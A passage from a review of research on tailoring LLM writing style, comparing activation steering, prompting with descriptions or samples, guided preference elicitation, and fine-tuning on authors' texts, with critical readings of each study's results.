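None of the 12 instructions involves a genre format, so the explanation for screenplays remains an inference. Five of them require a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector for "sections" cannot specify. The last row suggests using steering to reinforce an instruction when one is available. Combining the two worked better than the instruction alone on all four models, although the texts were usually a little less coherent.

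The vector itself may also be flawed. Subbiah and colleagues average over every token of a response, and scene headings make up only a small part of a screenplay, so the vector may reflect film vocabulary more than layout. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the best vectors come from just before the model produces the desired behaviour. A screenplay vector built from the tokens just before each heading and speaker's name might therefore work better.

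### Summaries, emails and several traits at once

A vector made from questions about coffee and exercise also has to work on the kinds of text people want. When Subbiah and colleagues applied their vectors to PLUME's summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, particularly in summaries. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly in both models.

The tweet vector instead improved considerably in both. Since the same vector works much better on another task, the tweet format can't be inherently impossible to steer. A likely reason for the improvement is that models answer general questions at length, whereas a summary is already short. Headers may do worse for the same reason, since a short summary rarely needs them. However, the judge also changed with the task, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4o with PLUME's scale of -2 to +2. Some of the gains and losses could come from differences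 in how the two judges score tweets and headers.

PLUME's users each have four preferences, so Subbiah and colleagues also tried combining vectors. They began with two traits, using the original questions and judge:

| Method | Qwen: trait score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between the vectors, then add them | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
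| Apply each vector at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average vectors of equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method of steering two traits at once lost at least 15 points of trait expression compared with steering one trait at a time. Only the methods that used steering vectors of equal length kept average coherence above 75, and one trait often dominated the other.

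With three or four traits, on PLUME's own tasks, expression fell further. Most methods scored zero or below with four. The equal-length methods became more coherent as the number of traits grew, which is less encouraging than it sounds. They add

α × (1/*n*) Σ *v*<sub>*j*</sub> / |*v*<sub>*j*</sub>|

where *n* is the number of traits and |*v*<sub>*j*</sub>| is the length of each vector. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push has length α/√*n*, so four traits get half the push that one would. Each trait's own share is only α/4. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of a vector, which means that with four traits each vector has a strength of about 0.5. Their search for single traits started at 1. The model may have stayed coherent because it was barely being steered, and the researchers themselves suggest that α should rise with the number of traits. The first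 two methods in the table keep the vectors closer to full strength, but they make the text incoherent.

Stating preferences in the prompt works far better than steering in this comparison. In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen2.5 model of the same size came close to the maximum score of 2 when the prompt stated all four preferences. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Prompting is therefore the better option for someone who can name their preferences.

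### How readers perceive a steered tone

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested steering by having people rate the output. They made vectors for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments that people had already labelled, without using instructions to write emotionally. For each emotion, they subtracted the average activation for the other categories from the average for that emotion. They then steered a version of Llama 3 8B at every layer. 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings, scoring the resulting texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for how easy they were to understand.

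| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the change for every emotion except surprise. But the highest strength was 0.35, and the texts generally became harder to understand above about 0.15, so the right-hand column overstates the effect possible in a usable email. Joy peaked at 4.63 before the highest setting. The model was also an "uncensored" version of Llama, which the researchers chose because it responded better to steering. An ordinary assistant might be harder to steer toward anger or disgust.

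Steering towards anger also made texts seem more disgusted and sadder. This could be a serious side effect in a complaint to a colleague, since disgust is more insulting than annoyance. By contrast, an automatic classifier's anger score for these texts rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2 out of 1, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Anyone relying on the classifier would have concluded that steering towards anger hardly worked.

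Readers often disagreed. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of anger ratings was 0.33 for a single reader and 0.79 for the average of ten. A steering strength that suits the average reader may therefore be wrong for a particular user.

### Unintended changes in tone

Steering with a vector unrelated to style can also change the tone. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used vectors for attitudes and behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. A model judge compared steered and unsteered answers from three models on 15 features of discourse. The differences were statistically significant in 86% of the 495 tests.

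Ambiguity and contradiction increased in more than 90% of the tests, although both remained uncommon. Formality fell significantly in 46% of tests and rose in 30%. The effect on emotional tone varied with the model and the behaviour. The results for formality and emotional tone are less certain than the headline figure, because the judge's agreement with a human annotator on them was barely high enough for the researchers to keep them.

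To undo such changes, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector for the affected feature. They tried this on six features, using answers where steering had moved the score from one end of the scale to the other. The second vector restored the original score in 78% of cases. About 93% of these successful corrections also kept the intended behaviour, measured only by whether the model still preferred the same one of two possible answers. When the second vector restored lost formality in Qwen, that preference stayed the same 61% of the time. People who checked 484 of the corrected texts found repetition in 16%.

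None of these vectors was for a style, so a style vector could have different side effects. Still, the results suggest that steering a formal email towards sarcasm could also change its formality, which might then need correcting separately.

### Steering from a writing sample

For users who can't describe their style, the vector has to come from their own writing. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, have a model rewrite the user's sample several times, each time trying to reverse one aspect of its style, for example by making figurative language literal. They subtract each rewrite's activations from the original's to get a vector for that aspect. They then merge the vectors for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, giving more weight to components that are large or consistent with the other aspects.

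The rewrites isolated tone more reliably than structure. GPT-4.1 rated how much each rewrite had changed six aspects of the text. When a rewrite was supposed to change only the tone, tone changed most in 93.5% of cases. For structure, the figure was 25.5%, because reorganising a text tends to change its wording and tone too. "Structure" here means how a writer organises a text, which is broader than a genre format. But a screenplay vector could easily have the same problem, since it is hard to turn a screenplay into ordinary prose without changing anything else.

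The aspects also interfere with one another. After Tran and colleagues removed the direction that the aspects share, 60% of the pairs of aspects pointed in partly opposite directions. This helps explain why simple averaging had a lower style score than their merging method (0.442 compared with 0.485). A single vector made without separating the aspects scored only 0.055.

The comparison between steering and descriptions is easiest to interpret for tweets rewritten by Llama 3.2 3B, because in several other cases the model produced texts many times longer than the original when it worked from a description.

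| Method | Similarity to the user's style | Preservation of meaning | Overlap with the sample's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample in the prompt | 0.821 | 0.472 | 0.406 |
| Best inferred description | 0.656 | 0.689 | 0.066 |
| Steering from the sample | 0.763 | 0.551 | 0.037 |

The model that saw the sample matched the style best, but largely by copying the sample's words. Steering matched the style better than the description did and copied very little, though it lost more of the meaning. With Qwen3 4B, steering had a larger advantage in style and lost less of the meaning, but the description-based tweets were more than three times as long as the originals.

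Tran and colleagues also asked people to compare the steered Qwen model's Reddit posts with those of TinyStyler, a model trained to imitate authors. Excluding ties, people preferred the steered model's posts in 114 of 185 judgments (62%). The participants did not compare the steered posts with text written from a description, so only automatic scores support steering's advantage over descriptions.

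## Tests with real writers and editors

Unlike PLUME's simulated users, real people have no list of preferences to score a text against. Researchers can ask a person whether a text sounds right, ask other readers, or have a program compare the text with the person's earlier writing, and these methods may give different results.

### How well people state their preferences

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people with no expertise in AI could write effective prompts. According to *DimSteer*, people often struggled, relying on fragile tricks and their own theories of how models behave. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so some of those problems have probably disappeared.

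*DimSteer* also mentions a "gulf of envisioning", in which users have trouble picturing what a model could write and so struggle to turn a vague aim into an instruction. A better model would not necessarily solve this problem. It is worse for writing than for many other tasks because the changes people want often concern style or feeling rather than facts.

One solution is to let the model draft the description. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) presents a text editor that describes the user's style and updates the description as they write. Users can edit the description or mark passages they like or dislike. Eighteen employees of a technology company, most of them content designers or researchers, used it to polish a travel blog post and write a short story. The description changed an average of 6.7 times per task, and fewer than two of those changes were the user's direct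 edits.

Participants rated how well they could communicate their intended style at 3.75 out of 5 on average. That is fairly good, but they write for a living, and in six responses they still asked for other ways to express style, such as menus of suggestions. The study had no comparison with ordinary prompting.

For *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use existing tools to write difficult emails, such as asking for a raise or ending a collaboration. Some participants wrote long prompts but left out important details. One called the recipient a "best friend" without explaining the history of the friendship. Others used a single label, such as "polite" or "casual", and often realised it didn't convey what they meant. Seven of the eight found preset tone categories too rigid or not expressive enough.

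Some participants wanted the tone to change within the email, so even a precise label for the whole message would not have been enough. One wanted to express frustration, sadness and apology in different parts of the message. Another wanted an informal introduction followed by a more formal justification.

Yao and colleagues then built a system in which the writer answers questions about the situation before the email is drafted. The questions cover, for example, how well the writer knows the recipient, which of them is more senior, and which emotions the email should avoid causing. Sixteen people compared the system with an ordinary chat window that also used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

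| | Ordinary prompt | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|
| Aspects of the situation covered | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| Length of the instructions | 112 words | 172 words |
| Time spent on instructions | 6 min 2 s | 10 min 21 s |
| Time spent revising | 9 min 22 s | 7 min 30 s |
| Rating of the first draft, out of 7 | 4.31 | 5.81 |
| Rating of the final email, out of 7 | 6.12 | 6.94 |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because picking an option from a panel takes less thought than mentioning the same thing unprompted. Everyone used the ordinary prompt first, so practice may have helped with the second email. Participants also rated their own emails, knowing which system had produced them. Still, a gain of 1.5 points for the first draft suggests that the ordinary prompts left out useful information.

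Most of the questions are about the reader and the occasion, not the prose. People may know the facts that determine the right tone without having a word for it. "My landlord is 80 and has always been kind to us" could easily produce a better email than "be warm but respectful".

People also seem to describe their preferences more easily once they have a draft to correct. One participant, who was asking a supervisor for a three-month extension, wanted the email to be more "concise" but said this was an abstract feeling and didn't just mean "shorter". After cutting some excessive praise of the supervisor, the participant saved the edit with a note about expressing appreciation concisely and avoiding an excessive tone. Each saved edit combines a short description like this with a before-and-after example, which the system could use to suggest similar changes in later emails. Saved edits of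 this kind accounted for about a third of all revisions in those emails.

### Whether writers recognise their own style

Writers' judgments of whether a text sounds like them may not match what a program measures. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 81 people chose tasks in which their personal style mattered, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts alone, and for others they edited a draft by OpenAI's o4-mini. A program trained to recognise authors then compared the texts.

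Editing made the drafts more like the participants' own writing, but the edited drafts were still closer to the model's style. An edited draft even resembled other people's edited drafts more than its editor's unassisted writing. The participants didn't seem to notice this. They rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and the correlation between their ratings and the program's was only 0.24.

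It isn't clear whether the participants' impressions or the program's results were more accurate. The participants may have overlooked some of the model's habits, or the program may have counted features they didn't care about. The comparison texts also came from different tasks, and someone's wedding vows probably don't sound much like their condolence letters. But if the participants did overlook the model's habits, they couldn't have asked it to drop them.

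Many of the edits were very small, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable" or "assistance" to "help". One person replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man", while others added clichés. Unusual punctuation and apparent typos also made the texts more like the person's own writing. Hardly anyone describing their style would think to mention that they prefer "help" to "assistance", let alone that they make typos, so samples or edits should capture these habits better than a description.

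Most participants were happy with the result. When asked how they would prefer to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone, and three chose using the draft unedited.

### Imitating 400 everyday authors

Even if people overlook their own habits, a model might pick them up from samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested this with texts by 400 people: 50 journalists, 150 email writers from the energy company Enron, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. They gave a model five of a person's texts and a summary of a sixth, and asked it to write the sixth in that person's style. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

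They used four measures of likeness:

- An attribution program guesses who wrote the text. It succeeds if the right person is among its first five guesses.
- A verification program decides whether the imitation and the real text have the same author.
- A style profile records measurable habits, such as word choice and syntax. The test is whether the text is closer to the right person's profile than to other people's.
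- GPTZero, a commercial detector, judges whether a human wrote the text.

The first six rows below are averages for the four models that Wang and colleagues tested both with and without samples. The last row is an average for three models on a smaller set of texts.

| Measure | News | Email | Forums | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, no samples | 86% | 28% | 19% | 18% |
| Attribution, five samples | 90% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
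| Verification, no samples | 94% | 85% | 53% | 9% |
| Verification, five samples | 96% | 96% | 61% | 19% |
| Judged human, no samples | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Judged human, five samples | 13% | 32% | 9% | 7% |
| Style profile, five samples | 60% | 72% | 72% | 83% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with the informal writing in blogs and forums. The attribution and verification scores with writing samples support this. But the news scores were almost as high without samples, when the model couldn't have known the journalist's style. The journalists cover different subjects, so the summary alone gives the programs a strong clue about who the author is.

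The improvement from adding samples is a better measure of imitation. Adding samples improved attribution by 31 percentage points for email, 22 for blogs, 11 for forums and 4 for news.

The genres rank in the opposite order when measured by style profiles. Imitations of blogs did best, at 83%, about the same as the bloggers' real posts (82%). Imitations of news did worst, at 60%, compared with 69% for the real articles.

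It is clearer that the imitations of informal writing fell well short of real posts. The attribution program included the author in its five guesses for 90% of real forum posts and 96% of real blog posts, but for only 30% of imitated forum posts and 40% of imitated blog posts. The detector's results are harder to interpret because they varied widely between models. It classified 54% of Gemini's emails as human but only 17% of GPT-4o's, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it may be better at detecting OpenAI's models.

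Scores hardly changed when the number of samples rose from two to ten. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made results worse, cutting attribution for emails from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues think such samples show too little of the person's range. They may also make it harder to separate the person's manner from the subject, as with a reviewer whose harsh emails are all about careless papers. This could be a problem for the many systems that retrieve a user's most similar earlier texts.

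These results weaken the idea that people can simply supply samples of whatever they can't describe. However, Wang and colleagues didn't test descriptions, so the results don't show that descriptions would have done better. They also used no human readers, and all their models date from early 2025 or before. The results are consistent with PLUME's finding that samples convey formats well, because a model could copy the layout of someone's blog and still not sound like that person.

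Repeated revision may help with real people's texts, as it did with PLUME's. In *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization*, a model drafts a review in the style of a real Yelp, Goodreads or Amazon user. A second model, which also sees the user's past reviews, criticises the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and relevance, and the first model revises it. After up to five rounds, a model judge's scores for similarity to the real review had risen by 9–12% (from 0.496 to 0.543 on Yelp). Some of this gain may not come from style, because the models also saw other people's reviews of the same product and the critic checked whether the draft covered the important points.

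### Editing summaries for children and managers

Gröner and Chiou made the most direct comparison between simulated users and people by running similar experiments with both. Each person edited ten summaries of encyclopedia articles for either a children's television programme or busy managers. GPT-4o wrote the summaries using either no information about the person, the person's last five edits, or a running list of preferences it had inferred from the edits.

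Gröner and Chiou scored each summary by its BERTScore similarity to the edited version, so a summary that needed few changes got a high score. When GPT-4o made the edits, summaries from both learning methods scored higher than the ordinary ones after a single edit, then stopped improving.

Among human participants, scores rose significantly between the first and last summaries only in the group with inferred preferences. This group had eight members, the group with past edits had 13, and the group with ordinary summaries had nine. All eight seem to have mainly cut sentences, with little or no rewording. Their scores could have risen because the summaries improved or because the participants were getting tired and changing less.

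Gröner and Chiou lean towards fatigue as the explanation. Inferring preferences took an extra step, so participants in that group waited longer for each summary, which may have put off those who cared most about the task. They conclude that neither method had a clear benefit, which contradicts their simulation.

They also excluded more than half of the 64 people who finished. Eighteen had taken less than five minutes, and 16 hadn't changed the first summary. Putting those 16 back didn't change the main result. But the result is weaker than it appears, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.002 for the improvement, while the accompanying *t* statistic of 2.24 implies about 0.02.

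The inferred preferences were often unhelpful, like the one about shortening summaries "significantly", which gave no length. Someone else cut a four-sentence summary about NotebookLM, a Google research tool, to two fairly plain sentences for children. GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences from this one edit, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a "lack of imagery or figurative language".

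The original summary had no imagery either, so the person had just not added any. But GPT-4o's prompt mentioned imagery and asked for preferences based on changes the user had made "(or not made)". GPT-4o thus turned a half-finished edit into a rule favouring dry prose, although the programme was supposed to be exciting and fun. When a real user leaves a feature unchanged, that is weak evidence of a preference, but a prompt with a long checklist can easily lead the model to treat it as an instruction.

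Tone was also hard to convey through samples. One participant in that group was still heavily rewriting the tenth summary, even though the model had by then seen five of their earlier edits. The draft described an emoji-only app as "amassing 70,000 reserved usernames", and the participant made it much chattier, adding "And do you know what?" and 13 emojis.

People and GPT-4o also edited very differently. These are the averages for the children's summaries:

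| | Edited by people | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 88 | 157 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Share of words that are different | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The last row partly follows from the first, because longer texts repeat more words. But GPT-4o also wrote simpler prose than people for the same audience. Gröner and Chiou describe its style as more extreme and more consistent than people's, which makes its preferences easier to infer. The differences were much smaller for managers.

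PLUME's samples are also exaggerated, so its scores are probably too optimistic for real people. But its users write from scratch, which avoids lazy editing. Few real people would do that just to train an assistant, although they could supply emails they have already written.

Even this experiment didn't test people's own preferences. The researchers assigned participants an audience to write for and advised them not to spend too long on each summary. Someone editing emails they were about to send might take more care and give the model more to learn from.

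### What readers thought of PROSE

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also checked their results with people, who read texts rather than writing them. Sixteen participants, three of them machine-learning researchers, chose between pairs of texts. One text in each pair came from a method the paper calls "PLUME+ICL", which almost certainly means PROSE combined with samples, since PLUME is the name of the test. The other came from either samples alone or CIPHER.

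Participants preferred the combined method to samples alone 69.4% of the time and to CIPHER 91.8% of the time. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say these results support their automatic evaluation. They at least suggest that the model judge's scores reflected differences people could see.

These percentages come from narrow evidence. Each comparison used only 20 pairs of texts, from two email users and two summary users with five runs each. The preferences belonged to PLUME's simulated users, so participants judged how well a text matched someone else's list of preferences.

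The experiment also doesn't show whether descriptions or samples are better, because participants never compared PROSE's descriptions alone with samples. The paper doesn't report emails and summaries separately, so the results might come mostly from one or the other. A more useful version would have people supply their own emails, then choose among new ones written from samples, from an inferred description, and from both.

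### Training a model on a writer's own texts

Fine-tuning requires neither descriptions nor samples in the prompt, but it usually needs a lot of text. *Show, Don't Tell*, by Shaikh and colleagues, presents DITTO, a method that gets more out of a few samples. DITTO assumes that users prefer their own texts to anything the model writes, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain.

Every pairing of a sample with a model's draft then counts as a choice by the user. Five emails, each paired with ten drafts, would give 50 comparisons for training. The assumption is convenient but not always true. A user may dislike a hurried email they sent last week, or want the assistant to write better than they do.

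Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested fine-tuning with far more text. They asked 28 people from leading creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task.

The writers and the models got the same prompts, each containing 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style, and details of what the new excerpt should cover. Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose the excerpts and write the descriptions. The study therefore tested good samples and a good description together.

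For the second part, the researchers fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works and divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the content of each passage, and the researchers trained the new version to write the passage from that description. They left the original passages that the human imitations were based on out of the training data.

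The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then compared the models' excerpts with the human imitations, without knowing which was which. (The writers never judged their own work.) The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. If *p* is the probability that a reader chooses the model's excerpt, the reported ratio is

odds ratio = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*)/*p*] = [*p*/(1 − *p*)]<sup>2</sup>

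An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the model's excerpt about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. Converted this way, the results are:

| Readers choosing the model's excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, according to trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, according to other readers | 51% | 80% |
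| Better written, according to trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, according to other readers | 57% | 70% |

Trained writers clearly thought that the prompted models had failed to capture the authors' styles. People did better with the same prompt, so a lack of information in it can't fully explain the failure. The models seem to have had trouble using what they were given, but the human writers may also have drawn on their own reading of the authors.

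The general readers showed no preference between the style of the prompted models and that of people, and they hardly agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the trained writers). A test with only general readers would have missed the models' failure, so when a small group of ordinary participants finds two imitations equally good, trained writers might still see a difference.

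The comparison between prompting and fine-tuning isn't perfectly matched, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and the fine-tuned ones only from GPT-4o. Still, fine-tuning raised the share of readers who preferred the model's excerpt on style for 29 of the 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points.

Fine-tuning also seems to have removed many of the models' own habits. Pangram, an AI detector, classified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, cliché density explained about 16% of the link between a high detector score and the trained writers' dislike of a text, but afterwards it explained almost none. This may be an advantage over descriptions and samples, which add instructions but leave the model's default style unchanged.

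Training and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Authors with more text didn't get better results, but even the smallest collection was too large to show whether a few emails would be enough. At the researchers' assumed training price of $25 per million tokens, the cheapest author required almost 0.9 million tokens, or roughly 3,000 emails of 300 tokens each if the training went through each text once.

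A novelist's published work is also more polished and consistent than most people's emails, and GPT-4o's training before the fine-tuning had probably covered many of these authors. Imitating the style of someone with 50 old emails and no books would be much harder.
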